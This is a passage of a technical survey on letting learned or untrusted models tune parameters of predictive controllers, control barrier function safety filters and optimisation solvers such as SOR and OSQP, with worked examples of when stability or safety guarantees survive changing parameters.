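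The main contribution is faster training. The MPC solver can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the planned trajectory, and whether that would improve the plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns only from how the car drives. The new method still evaluates the network on the car's driving, but also uses the solver's calculations to guide training. In one of its four versions, training takes larger steps when the two signals agree and smaller ones when they conflict.

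In simulations of two race cars that exceed 80 metres per second, the method matched the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning with up to 70.6 per cent fewer training samples. On the Monza circuit, the version that adjusts the step size kept the car within 33 centimetres of the line, compared with 1.5 metres for an expert's fixed weights. The ride was less smooth, with a peak jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of 43 m/s³ instead of 16. The same MPC has driven real race cars, but hand-written rules chose the weights.

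None of this proves stability under changing weights, and the paper does not claim that it does. The method sets no minimum time between weight changes (a dwell time), and the learned policies make short, sharp changes to some weights around braking and bends. Limits on individual weights can also allow bad combinations, as individual limits do in drone autopilots.

Recursive feasibility is uncertain as well. The simulated cars are deliberately different from the MPC's model, so the rest of the previous plan may no longer stay within the limits. During training, an episode ends if the car leaves the track or the solver fails repeatedly. Ending the episode is a sensible precaution in a simulator, but a real car would need a verified fallback.

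### Proofs that allow the weights to vary

Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña (2009), in *Multiobjective model predictive control*, offer a parameter check with a proof for linear plants. The designer specifies several objectives, such as fast response and low sensitivity to noise, and the MPC minimises a weighted sum of them. They warn that arbitrary changes of weight may cause instability. At each step, their algorithm therefore does the following:

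1. It takes the leftover plan and calculates its cost under the old weights.
2. It receives the desired new weights, which may come from any source.
3. It chooses the permitted weights closest to the desired ones. Weights are permitted if the best plan under them costs no more than the leftover plan did under the old ones.

The optimal cost then falls at every step even though the weights change. The old weights always pass the check, so the controller always has weights it can use. In the two-input example, the first attempt to switch from A to B fails the check because it would raise the cost to 18.2, while the leftover plan has a cost of 4.3. If the controller keeps A for one more step, the state becomes (0, 0.06). There, B has a cost of 0.005 and the leftover plan has a cost of 0.020, so the switch passes.

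The weights must also add up to one. Without this rule, a setter could multiply all of B's weights by 0.2, including those on the state. The best plan would stay the same, but its cost would drop from 18.2 to 3.6 and pass the check. By rescaling the weights this way at every switch, the setter could make the state grow while the calculated cost fell.

Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña acknowledge that the most restrictive condition is that a single backup controller and terminal set must work for every objective, though each objective may have its own terminal cost. Their simulations combine a slow controller that handles noise well with a fast one that does not. Over 100 runs, the slow controller took an average of 7.1 steps to reduce the state to a tenth of its initial size, the fast one took 3.1, and the combination took 4.1. The combination's input was almost as insensitive to noise as the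 slow controller's. The check therefore left enough freedom for the changing weights to be useful.

*Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2025) proves stability for nonlinear plants under any sequence of preferences between objectives. The method restricts the plan instead of the preferences. No objective may be higher than it was at the previous step, and the new plan must do at least as well as the plan left over from that step on at least one objective. That objective falls by at least its stage cost and the others do not rise, so the sum of all the objectives falls. The sum does not depend on the preferences, so it is a Lyapunov function for every sequence of them.

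Here too, all objectives need a shared backup controller and terminal set, and each stage cost must be positive whenever the state is away from the target. A numerical solver may return a plan that fails the second requirement. The program can detect this by comparing the new plan's costs with those of the leftover plan, and apply the leftover plan instead. An untrusted network can then choose the preferences freely, as long as trusted code enforces the limits on each objective and makes the comparison.

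Both theorems assume an exact model and a fixed target. Some changes in cost move the target, as when a new electricity price changes the cheapest operating point of a factory. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) reviews schemes for this case that let the optimiser choose a temporary target along with the plan. One scheme adds a constraint that stops the cost at the temporary target from rising between steps. A race car also has a moving target, because it follows a line along the track, and its model is never exact, so neither stability proof applies directly to the racing controllers. They could still use the check on the cost of the leftover plan, but they would need a new proof that allows for model error and a moving target.

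## Safety filters with learned tuning

An untrusted model can change the weights of a predictive controller without breaking its hard limits, because the weights do not appear in the limits. Many robots don't plan ahead and instead rely on a safety filter, a small program between the controller and the motors that changes a command only if it would bring the machine too close to danger too quickly. A tuning parameter determines what counts as too quickly, and some engineers let a neural network choose it. That parameter is part of the safety rule, so the argument about weights doesn't apply to it.

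Most such filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a cart rolling towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. Far from danger h may fall quickly, and at the edge of the safe set it may not fall at all. Designers often use a straight line, α(h) = α·h, so the tuning is a single number α.

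At each step, the filter looks for the input closest to the proposed one, among those that satisfy this inequality and the machine's input limits. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, which can enforce several barriers at once.

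### When any tuning is safe

Suppose the cart reaches each commanded speed instantly. If h is the distance d and v is the closing speed, the rule becomes v ≤ α·d. When the controller commands 6 m/s at a distance of 8 m, the filter reduces the speed to 4 m/s if α = 0.5 and leaves the command unchanged if α = 2.

At the wall, d = 0, so the rule becomes v ≤ 0 for every α. Away from the wall, if α never exceeds a bound A, the distance shrinks at a rate of at most A times its current value, so after t seconds it is still at least e^(−At) times its starting value. The cart therefore never reaches the wall, even if an adversary picks a new α between 0 and A at every instant. This is an any-sequence guarantee, so the parameter check only has to keep α between 0 and A.

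Without an upper bound on α, a setter could choose α = 4/d, which allows 4 m/s all the way to the wall. A digital filter also needs a specific bound, because the cart keeps moving between corrections. At ten corrections per second, the cart can hit the wall before the next correction if α is above 10.

The argument also assumes that the input acts directly on ḣ and that the motor can deliver any input the filter computes. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, points out that many demonstrations of safe controllers use machines that nearly meet these assumptions, such as robot arms modelled as obeying velocity commands. These machines can stay safe around stationary obstacles by stopping, so a successful test on one is little evidence that a similar controller would keep a car safe.

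### A car needs room to brake

A car's brakes change its speed, and the speed then changes the distance. The input therefore affects h only through its second derivative, and the filter needs a second condition, called a higher-order CBF. The first rule, v ≤ α·d, becomes a requirement on the state. The quantity b = α·d − v measures how far the car is from breaking it, and the filter requires ḃ ≥ −κ·b, where κ is a second tuning parameter. With α constant, the deceleration must be at least

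α·v − κ(α·d − v).

On the boundary, where v = α·d, the last term vanishes and the filter needs a deceleration of α·v.

Suppose the brakes provide at most 5 m/s² and the obstacle is stationary. At a distance of d = 8 m, setting α = 0.5 permits a speed of 4 m/s and requires a deceleration of 2 m/s², which the brakes can provide. Setting α = 2 permits 16 m/s and requires 32 m/s². The stopping distance from 16 m/s is 25.6 m, so the car hits the obstacle even though it obeyed the speed rule until the brakes could no longer slow it fast enough.

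Since v = α·d on the boundary, the required deceleration is α²·d, and the brakes can provide it only up to a distance of 5/α². Therefore α = 0.5 is valid up to 20 m, but α = 2 only up to 1.25 m. Kim calls h a candidate CBF until someone verifies that every state in the claimed safe set has a permitted input under the real input limits. If the quadratic program has no solution at some state, the filter's output there is undefined and the theorem no longer applies.

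Lowering α can also cause trouble. A car travelling at 6 m/s with 8 m left to stop satisfies the rule for α = 2, which allows 16 m/s. If the setter jumps to α = 0.5, the limit drops to 4 m/s and the car breaks the rule, although it could stop within 3.6 m. κ determines how quickly the filter then corrects the violation. The results below assume that the controller proposes no braking of its own.

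| κ | Deceleration required at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 m/s² | the car hits the obstacle at 1 m/s after 2.8 seconds |
| 1 | 5 m/s² | the car slows down and never reaches the obstacle |
| 2 | 7 m/s² | the program has no solution |

In the first row, the program always has a solution and the brakes never reach full force. The car still crashes because the filter brings the speed back to the new limit too slowly.

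The same failure can occur without the jump from α = 2, when the setter switches between two values that are each valid for the whole range up to 20 m. Suppose the car is at 8 m and moving at 4 m/s, with α = 0.5 and κ = 0.25. The car never reaches the obstacle if the setter holds α at 0.5, but hits it at about 1.7 m/s if the setter switches to the much stricter value of 0.05. A check against a list of approved values would accept both settings, and a human reviewer might well welcome the change as a precaution.

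### The missing term

The formula for the deceleration assumed that α was constant. When α changes, b changes too, even if the car's motion does not. The full requirement is a deceleration of at least

α·v − α̇·d − κ(α·d − v),

where α̇ is the rate of change of α. At 8 m and 4 m/s, with α = 0.5, the constant-α formula requires 2 m/s², which leaves 3 m/s² of braking in reserve. Each 0.1 per second by which α falls uses up 0.8 m/s² of it, so α can fall by at most 0.375 per second. At 20 m and 10 m/s there is no reserve, and α must not fall at all. A jump is an infinitely fast change, which no brakes can follow.

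Raising α, by contrast, makes the extra term reduce the required braking. At 8 m and 4 m/s, raising α by 0.25 per second reduces the required braking to zero. If the setter keeps raising α just fast enough, the car can coast at 4 m/s until, at 1.6 m, α has reached 2.5 and only full braking can prevent a crash. The check must therefore cap α at its largest valid value as well as limit how fast it changes. The rate limit must stop α from falling faster than 5/d − α² per second, which depends on the current distance. With both rules, the filter has a restricted-sequence guarantee.

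### Parameters with their own dynamics

Parwana and Panagou (2023) build this extra term into the theory in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*. They treat the tuning parameters as additional state variables that follow their own equations and stay within a closed and bounded set. The more times h must be differentiated before the input appears, the more derivatives of the parameters enter the condition. For a car, the method sets the second derivative of α and the first derivative of κ.

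In their main theorem, Parwana and Panagou prove that the safe set is forward invariant if and only if, at every future time, some input satisfies all the barrier conditions with their changing parameters. The proof of sufficiency resembles the argument for the cart. Because the parameters stay in a bounded set, one worst-case function limits how fast each barrier can fall. But an engineer needs to know whether such an input exists at every future time, and they acknowledge that their definition doesn't provide a way to compute the right parameter set. Kim warns more generally that a safety theorem is empty if nobody verifies its assumption that a safe input exists.

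They also provide an algorithm that, at each step, predicts the next state, calculates the lowest value of each parameter that keeps the conditions satisfiable, and raises the desired value to that minimum if it is lower. The desired value may come from any rule, so the algorithm can be used to check parameters. For the car at 8 m and 6 m/s, α must be at least v/d = 0.75, so the algorithm blocks the jump to 0.5.

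However, these are only lower limits. At 8 m and 15 m/s, α = 2 is acceptable if κ is at least 25, even though the car needs 22.5 m to stop. As the car approaches the boundary, the required κ grows without limit. The algorithm keeps the program solvable by loosening the rule, which works only while the car has room to brake and just delays the failure if the setter has used up that room.

In one cruise-control simulation, a car travelling at 20 m/s follows a slowing vehicle that starts 100 m ahead. The car can brake at no more than 0.4 times the acceleration of gravity. With fixed parameters, the program no longer has a solution at some point before the 50-second run ends. With the algorithm, one parameter rises from 0.7 as the car nears its braking limit and later returns to 0.7, and the car keeps its minimum distance throughout. In another simulation, where a robot is caught between two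 moving obstacles, the algorithm always delays failure but does not always prevent it.

That second simulation also shows why the argument for the cart covers only one barrier. Suppose a robot that obeys speed commands has a stationary obstacle 1 m ahead, while a second obstacle 1 m behind approaches at 2 m/s. With α = 0.5, the front barrier limits the robot's forward speed to 0.5 m/s and the rear one requires at least 1.5 m/s, so the filter has no solution, however powerful the motor. A low constant α was the cautious choice for the car, but it causes the failure here. With α = 2, any speed from 0 to 2 m/s satisfies both barriers, and the robot is safe if the rear obstacle stops after half a metre.

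Parwana and Panagou also adapt α by a measure of trust. A robot raises α towards neighbours that keep clear and lowers it towards those that approach, which gives more direct routes than fixed values. A hostile neighbour could exploit this by keeping clear until α is high and then turning. To guard against this, they rely on a known bound on how much any neighbour's velocity, including an adversary's, can change between two observations.

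### A network that judges candidates

The one-step algorithm fails because it doesn't look far enough ahead. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2026) proposes Online Adaptive CBF (OA-CBF), which validates each parameter over a finite horizon. A candidate passes if the current state satisfies its rule and the predicted motion, with the candidate held constant, satisfies the barrier conditions throughout the horizon. The controller must choose a new parameter before that horizon ends, so the validation covers the whole time each parameter is in use.

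Checking a parameter over too short a horizon can approve an unsafe setting. Suppose the car has 8 m in which to stop and is moving at 10 m/s, with α = 2 and κ = 5. The filter requires no braking for the next 0.1 seconds, so a check over 0.1 seconds passes this setting. But the car needs 10 m to stop, so no later choice of α can keep it safe. Validation over successive intervals keeps the car safe only if a valid parameter always exists at the next update. One way to ensure this is to require every validated motion to end with the car at rest at a safe distance. If no new candidate passes, the controller can then keep the old parameter, much as predictive control falls back on its previous plan.

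Simulating every candidate in real time would take too long, so Kim and colleagues train a neural network on simulations run in advance. Earlier methods trained a network to output the parameter directly. In OA-CBF, the network receives a candidate and predicts how risky it is and how much it would delay the robot. At each update, the method does the following:

1. It samples candidates near the current parameter and discards those whose rule the current state already breaks. This would block the car's jump to α = 0.5.
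2. Three separately trained networks predict the risk of each remaining candidate. If they disagree too much, the method rejects the candidate, since disagreement suggests a situation unlike the training data.
3. Each network also predicts how uncertain the risk is. The method averages the worst 5 per cent of the outcomes that each network considers possible, and rejects the candidate if any of these averages is above a threshold.
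4. Among the candidates that remain, it chooses the one with the least predicted delay.

The training simulations run long enough for the robot to reach its goal if it can, and they heavily penalize collisions and programs without a solution. The predictions therefore reflect more than the next few steps. But the published algorithm doesn't specify what to do if it rejects every candidate.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four kinds of robot, with 100 trials each. A trial failed if the robot violated the obstacle constraint or the program no longer had a solution. One baseline was BarrierNet, an earlier method in which a network outputs the filter's parameters directly.

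| Method | Unicycle robot | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Car-like model, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed parameters | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| High fixed parameters | 39% | 4% | 21% | 84% |
| BarrierNet | 60% | 29% | not tested | 75% |
| OA-CBF, sees only the nearest obstacle | 11% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| OA-CBF, sees all detected obstacles | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The unicycle robot took an average of 31.1 seconds to reach its goal with low fixed parameters and 10.8 seconds with the full version of OA-CBF. In a separate simulation of an aircraft that slows from cruise to hover, OA-CBF kept the parameters low at 20 m/s and raised them as the aircraft slowed. The aircraft landed in about 10 seconds with OA-CBF and 13.5 seconds with low fixed parameters. High fixed parameters led to a collision.

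This is strong evidence that adapting the parameters saves time, but weaker evidence that judging candidate parameters is safer than outputting parameters. Kim and colleagues trained BarrierNet without hard input limits and then tested it with them, which probably caused some of its failures. In three of the four tests, OA-CBF also used a predictive controller that plans several steps ahead, while BarrierNet's filter considers only the current moment. A method that never fails in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 per cent.

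### What a learned validator proves

If every parameter in use had really passed validation, the robot would stay safe while each one was active. But the certificate depends on a network's predictions of which parameters pass, and nobody has proved those predictions correct.

The two statistical tests don't fill this gap. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction on 200,000 simulated trajectories to set the threshold for disagreement. The resulting theorem guarantees that at least 95 per cent of trajectories like those in the training data stay below the threshold. This limits how often the method rejects familiar situations, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones, which safety depends on. When a candidate passes the risk test, each network's prediction gives it at least a 95 per cent probability of being safe. But if all three networks are wrong in the same way, a dangerous candidate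 can pass both tests.

The results for the two versions of OA-CBF suggest that this happens. Both used the same kind of ensemble and the same training labels and statistical tests. In one version, the networks' input included only the nearest obstacle, so the tests could not account for any others. In trials with the unicycle robot, that version failed 11 per cent of the time and the other never failed.

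Choosing the fastest accepted candidate raises the chance of using a dangerous parameter, because those that the networks wrongly classify as safe often look fast too. An untrusted model that proposed the candidates could raise the chance further by searching for such errors. Suppose the validator wrongly accepts one dangerous candidate in 10,000. At 20 proposals per second, a model that proposes only dangerous values would get one accepted about every eight minutes, even if it learned nothing from the rejections.

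In *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, Li, Li and Chen (2026) calculate how much prediction error such a pipeline can tolerate. They compare the real controller with an ideal one that knows the true risk of every candidate. If the ideal controller satisfies the safety condition with a margin δ, the real one also satisfies it as long as the prediction error is at most δ/(L₁L₂), where L₁ is the sensitivity of the condition to the parameters and L₂ is the sensitivity of the chosen parameters to the predictions. For example, if δ = 1, L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 5, the predictions may be off by at most 0.1.

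The result is useful because it identifies what someone would have to measure. It assumes that the ideal controller is safe, so it cannot show that adapting the parameters is safe. It also requires a bound on the largest error anywhere in the operating range. Li and colleagues removed the most harmful 10 per cent of the training data, which reduced the average error by 35.6 per cent and cut collisions in a test with 16 obstacles from three to none, but a lower average doesn't bound the largest error. They add a probabilistic bound on the largest error that treats errors as random effects of training. That assumption would not hold for a systematic blind spot or a network that somebody has tampered with.

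The theorem itself also has a gap, because its safety condition is for constant parameters and omits the term for their rate of change. The car that crashed after the jump to α = 0.5 with κ = 0.25 satisfied that condition at every moment. Li and colleagues select parameters with a smooth rule, which rules out jumps, but parameters that change smoothly and quickly can have almost the same effect.

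### Gains that a setter may choose freely

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove the validator. They replace α(h) with a neural network that depends on both the state and h, and train it together with the controller. A final layer moves the controller's command into the permitted set, so the robot doesn't have to solve a quadratic program while it runs. Their theorem guarantees forward invariance if the learned function is zero at h = 0, doesn't change too abruptly with h, and leaves at least one permitted command at every state.

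The first requirement is easy to build in by multiplying an ordinary α(h) by the network's output. The last is an assumption that the network can violate. Zhao and colleagues start from a CBF that is valid for some α, but their network's output has no lower limit, and a smaller multiplier makes the condition stricter and may leave no permitted input.

In their first test, a simulated robot steers around three obstacles by choosing its velocity. The learned version violated no constraints and had an average cost of 226, compared with 379 for the better of two fixed settings. This robot can always stop instantly, so the test is a weak test of the assumption. In a second test, a simulated aircraft, which cannot stop, also violated no constraints, but this doesn't show that a permitted input exists at every state. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*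 (2025) also makes these functions trainable and dependent on the state, and gives a sufficient condition for the program to have a solution.

A simple check that keeps the multiplier on α between 1 and some upper bound would remove the assumption. If the original α leaves a permitted input at every safe state, multiplying it by 1 or more only loosens the condition, so the same input remains permitted. This also works with several barriers, as long as the original functions leave an input that satisfies all the barrier conditions.

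For the car, we can similarly fix α and let the model set κ. With α = 0.5 and distances up to 20 m, the brakes can always keep the car within the set of states where v ≤ 0.5d. On the boundary of this set, κ drops out of the condition, as α did for the cart, so the model can change κ at any time between zero and an upper bound. A high κ lets the car drive freely until it is close to the limit, while a low κ makes it brake early.

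The model can even set α, provided that α never exceeds 0.5, κ is at least 0.5, and the filter brakes fully whenever the program has no solution. If a filter that meets these conditions uses the constant-α formula, a car that starts with v ≤ 0.5d stays within that limit, whatever the order of the α values. In the earlier example, switching α from 0.5 to 0.05 caused a crash with κ = 0.25, but with κ = 0.5 the car keeps to v = 0.5d and never reaches the obstacle.

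All of this depends on knowing a set of states that the machine can always stay inside. For the car, this set follows from the stopping distance, v²/10. Kim and colleagues note that the standard method of computing such sets on a grid is generally limited to about five state variables, and their 3D quadrotor has twelve. For larger machines, engineers can use a smaller set that they can verify, such as the states from which a simple backup controller can bring the machine to a safe stop. A learned validator can then choose among parameters that keep the machine in that set, so a wrong prediction delays the machine but does not cause a collision.

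## Optimisation solvers with learned step parameters

Predictive controllers and most safety filters rely on a solver, a program that finds the best input by repeatedly improving a guess. The proofs for those controllers assume that the solver returns the right answer. Solvers have parameters, such as the length of each step, and researchers now train networks to choose them because good choices save time. A bad choice may only slow the solver down, but it can prevent some solvers from ever reaching the answer.

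### Step sizes that can come in any order

Gradient descent is the simplest such method. To minimise the cost ½Lx², it repeatedly subtracts η times the slope Lx from x, where η is the step size and L is the curvature of the cost. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηL. This is the cruise-control equation from the first section, with ηL in place of the gain. So x converges to the minimum for any sequence of step sizes between 0 and 2/L that stays at least some fixed distance from both limits, even if an adversary chooses the sequence.

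With several variables, the curvature differs between directions, and L is the largest curvature. For a quadratic cost, the error in each principal direction shrinks independently by its own factor. The length of the error is therefore a shared Lyapunov function for all the allowed step sizes.

This any-sequence guarantee makes the solver somewhat slower. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 10, so the limit on η is 0.2. A step with η = 1 removes the error in the shallow direction but multiplies the error in the steep direction by −9. A second step with η = 0.1 removes the remaining error, solving the problem exactly. A parameter check would rightly reject the first step, because a setter that kept choosing it would make the error grow ninefold each time. Within the limit, every step leaves at least 80 per cent of the error in the shallow direction, so reducing that error a thousandfold takes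 at least 31 steps.

Successive over-relaxation (SOR) is another method with this kind of guarantee. It solves a system of linear equations Ax = b by correcting one unknown at a time:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ω·rᵢ/aᵢᵢ,

where rᵢ is the current error in equation i, aᵢᵢ is the coefficient of xᵢ in that equation, and ω is the relaxation factor. With ω = 1, the correction makes equation i hold exactly. A larger ω overshoots on purpose, because later corrections to the other unknowns will disturb equation i again.

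*Adaptive SOR methods based on the Wolfe conditions* (2018) states the classical result for constant ω. Convergence requires ω to lie between 0 and 2, and this is also sufficient if A is symmetric positive definite, meaning that A is symmetric and xᵀAx is positive for every nonzero x. For such a matrix, the solution is also the lowest point of the energy E = ½xᵀAx − bᵀx. Substituting the correction into E shows that each one lowers it by

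ω(2 − ω)·rᵢ²/(2aᵢᵢ).

The drop in the energy E is positive for every ω between 0 and 2, so E is a Lyapunov function shared by all these values of ω. If ω stays between 0.1 and 1.9, each correction lowers E by at least 19 per cent of the most that changing that unknown could achieve. The learned model can therefore change ω at every correction within this range, and SOR still converges. *On the equivalence between SOR-type methods for linear systems and discrete gradient* (2017) derives SOR from this decrease in E and confirms that it occurs at every correction.

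The argument still holds when the unknowns cannot be negative. *Adaptive projected SOR algorithms for nonnegative quadratic programming* (2021) covers a version that replaces any negative result with zero. Zero then lies between the old value and the proposed one, and since E is a bowl-shaped curve along that line, E cannot be higher at zero than at the old value.

The choice of ω still greatly affects speed. Suppose each unknown in a pair of equations has a coefficient of 1 in its own equation and 0.99 in the other. In the long run, each pass over both unknowns leaves 98 per cent of the error with ω = 1 but 76 per cent with ω = 1.76. The best value depends on the matrix and usually takes too much computation to find. *Learning to Relax* (2023) studies a learner that picks ω for each of a long series of related systems, using only the number of iterations the solver took on earlier ones.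 It proves that the average number of iterations approaches that of the best single ω as the series grows. A second learner, given extra information about each system, approaches the average achieved by choosing the best ω every time. SOR would still solve every system if an adversary replaced the learner, but these theorems, which concern only speed, would no longer hold.

### The penalty and the relaxation in OSQP

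Controllers usually need a solver that can also handle limits. A quadratic program asks for the x that minimises ½xᵀPx + qᵀx while each entry of Ax stays between a lower limit in the list l and an upper limit in the list u. Predictive control of a linear plant produces one such program at every time step. Stellato, Banjac and colleagues (2020), in *OSQP*, describe an open-source solver of that name, which uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The idea is to treat the cost and the limits separately and then force the two results to agree. OSQP stores x, a copy z of Ax that always obeys the limits, and a list y with one price per constraint. Leaving out a small term that keeps the equations solvable, each iteration does the following:

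1. It finds the x with the lowest total of cost, price and penalty. The penalty is ρ/2 times the squared distance between Ax and z.
2. It blends the result with the old copy, giving w = α·Ax + (1 − α)·z.
3. It clips w + y/ρ to the limits, which gives the new z.
4. It adds ρ(w − new z) to y, so the price rises wherever the two copies still disagree.

The penalty ρ sets how strongly the solver penalises disagreement in each iteration. The relaxation parameter α plays a similar role to ω in SOR, and OSQP sets it to 1.6 by default.

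OSQP measures progress with two residuals and stops when both are below a tolerance. The primal residual, Ax − z, is the remaining difference between the copies. The dual residual, Px + q + Aᵀy, is the part of the objective's gradient that the multipliers y don't balance. If the program has a solution, both residuals go to zero for every constant ρ above 0 and every constant α between 0 and 2.

### A penalty that keeps changing

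That result is a fixed-parameter guarantee, and a problem with two lines shows that it doesn't cover endless changes of ρ. Suppose ADMM has to find where the horizontal axis crosses a line at 45 degrees. One copy of the point must lie on the sloping line and the other on the axis. Let s be the position of the copy on the axis and t the price of vertical disagreement. Both are zero at the solution. With α = 1, the four steps reduce to

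new s = (s − t/ρ)/2, new t = (ρs + t)/2.

The quantity V = ρs² + t²/ρ halves at every iteration for any constant penalty ρ, so no constant penalty is better than another here. But V depends on ρ, so changing ρ can increase it. If the setter alternates between ρ = 10 and ρ = 0.1, a solver that starts at s = 1 and t = 0 first moves to (0.5, 5), and V for ρ = 10 falls from 10 to 5. With ρ = 0.1, however, V at the new state is 250, because t² now has a hundred times the weight. The second iteration moves the solver to (−24.75, 2.5), and after four iterations s is about 606. The error grows more than 24-fold every two iterations, even though the problem is simple enough to solve with a drawing.

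In this example, seven iterations between changes would be enough, since a change can raise V by at most a factor of 100 and seven halvings reduce it by a factor of 128. For many quadratic programs, nobody knows in advance how fast V falls, so the necessary waiting time can't be calculated.

Hand-written rules for ρ face the same difficulty. The common rule doubles ρ when the primal residual is more than ten times the dual residual, halves it in the opposite case, and sets no limit on the number of changes. *ADMM Penalty Parameter Selection by Residual Balancing* (2017) examines and criticises this rule. OSQP changes ρ only if the new value is at least five times larger or smaller, and usually does so once or twice per problem. Stellato and colleagues limited the changes mainly to save time, because ρ appears in the matrix that step 1 must factorise, and every new ρ requires a new factorisation.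 They concede that convergence is hard to prove if ρ changes at every iteration, but say that it holds if the changes stop after a fixed number of iterations.

Freezing the parameters works because the fixed-parameter theorem allows any starting point. Whatever the setter did before the freeze, it left the solver at some finite x, z and y, and the theorem applies from there. Freezing is harder in a controller, which has to keep adapting for as long as the plant runs. A solver starts afresh with each problem, so the setter can choose parameters freely at the start of each one.

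### Networks that choose the penalty

The best-known early attempt to learn ρ is RLQP, which Ichnowski, Jain and colleagues presented in *Accelerating Quadratic Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A small network takes the residuals as input and sets either one ρ for the whole problem or one for each constraint. It is trained with a reward that is higher the sooner the solver finishes. RLQP was up to three times as fast as OSQP on standard problems. Ichnowski and colleagues had to limit the number of steps in training because "bad actions can cause the solver to fail to converge".

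They also tested the trained networks on 12 problems from a public library that didn't resemble the training problems. On one of them, OSQP finished in 0.1 seconds, while both versions of RLQP reached the iteration limit or the 300-second time limit without an answer. On another, OSQP reached the limit and the RLQP version with separate penalties finished in one second.

*Deep FlexQP* (2025) describes networks that set both ρ and α from the residuals, and *Reinforcement learning for adaptive interior point methods in convex quadratic programming* (2025) applies RLQP's approach to a different family of solvers. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Parameter Selection for Distributed Optimal Power Flow*, Zeng, Molzahn and colleagues (2021) used a network to choose ADMM penalties for electricity grids and cut the number of iterations by up to 59 per cent. Their problem is not convex, which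 roughly means that its cost function or limits can create several separate low points. They note that a poor penalty can make ADMM diverge on such problems, so there may be no fixed-parameter guarantee to extend.

### Changes with a finite total

For convex problems, there is now a theorem that covers a learned setter. Lin, Goulart and Furieri (2026), in *Learning Over-Relaxation Policies for ADMM with Convergence Guarantees*, let both ρ and α differ between constraints and change at every iteration. They prove that both residuals go to zero and the cost approaches its optimum under these conditions:

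- every ρ stays between two fixed positive bounds;
- every α stays between two fixed bounds strictly inside 0 and 2;
- the relative changes of all these parameters have a finite sum over the whole run.

The problem must also be convex and have a solution with matching Lagrange multipliers, and step 1 and its counterpart for z must always be solvable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that x converges to a single point, because a problem can have several optimal solutions.

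Earlier work had proved parts of this result. According to *Adaptive ADMM with Spectral Penalty Parameter Selection* (2016), He and colleagues proved in 2000 that ADMM with a changing penalty converges if either the relative increases or the relative decreases in the penalty have a finite sum. *Adaptive Consensus ADMM for Distributed Optimization* (2017) used a similar bound for penalties that differ between constraints. Lin and colleagues add the relaxation parameter, the one they want a network to choose.

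The proof combines z and y into a single vector and measures its squared distance from a solution, weighting each constraint by 1/(αρ). If the parameters are fixed, each iteration reduces this squared distance by at least (2/α_max − 1) times the squared length of the step, where α_max is the upper bound on α. This factor is 0.25 when the bound is 1.6 and 0.026 when it is 1.95. It reaches zero at 2, so the bound must stay below 2.

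Changing the parameters alters the weights and can raise the distance, as the change of penalty did in the example with two lines. Lin and colleagues show that a small relative change raises the distance by a correspondingly small proportion. If every change could add 10 per cent, a hundred changes could multiply the distance by almost 14,000. If the changes add 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the total increase stays below 22 per cent. When the percentages have a finite sum, the distance stays bounded, so the steps must shrink to zero, and the residuals shrink with them. The shrinking budgets for replacing neural controllers are based on the same arithmetic.

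In the experiments, a network chooses α between 1.25 and 1.95 once every ten iterations. After 500 iterations, the program freezes α at its last value, which makes the sum of changes finite. Lin and colleagues mention an alternative, multiplying each proposed change by a factor that decays over time. For each of five families of problems, they trained a separate network on 160 small examples and tested it on 100 larger ones. With ρ fixed, the networks reduced the average number of iterations by 15 to 18 per cent in every family. Since α doesn't appear in the factorised matrix, the fewer iterations also reduced running time.

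This reduction is small compared with what OSQP's hand-written rule for ρ achieves. In a test on predictive control, a network that set α cut the average from 891 iterations to 733, while OSQP's rule alone cut it to 141. Using both gave 126 at best and saved almost no time. But changing ρ frequently takes a lot of time. An older adaptive method solved one family of problems in an average of 31 iterations, compared with 176 for OSQP, yet took almost ten times as long because it did so many factorisations.

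### Without the freeze

Lin and colleagues also report stable convergence in runs without the freeze, and note that their theorem doesn't cover those runs. Their lemma does cover the case where all constraints share a single α and ρ never changes. A new α then multiplies every weight by the same number, so the distance with weights 1/ρ falls however α changes, and the setter can keep changing α between 1.25 and 1.95 forever. This is an any-sequence guarantee, and it only requires checking that α stays in that range.

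With a separate α for each constraint, the freeze is necessary. An example is the same two lines crossing at about 5.7 degrees, with ρ = 1. One setting uses α = 1.25 for the horizontal coordinate and 1.95 for the vertical one, and the other reverses these values. If the setter keeps either setting throughout, about 15 per cent of the error is left after 500 iterations. If it switches between them every ten iterations, the error grows by about 45 per cent every 20 iterations and reaches 10,000 times its original size by iteration 500. Every value is within the range Lin and colleagues used, and the changes come no more often than theirs did. Their networks had learned to reduce the error, so it isn't surprising that their unfrozen runs never showed this growth.

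The freeze and the limit on the range of α must both be in trusted code. In the experiments, the network's last layer keeps α in range, which is enough if nobody has tampered with the network. Clipping α in a separate line of code would also protect against tampering.

If the penalty ρ can change, it must eventually be frozen too. OSQP updates ρ based on the residuals, which α affects, so a network that controls only α can still cause changes in ρ. Lin and colleagues saw this happen in ordinary runs, where some choices of α led to extra factorisations. A counter that stops the updates after a fixed number of changes prevents the network from changing ρ indefinitely.

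### Checking the answer

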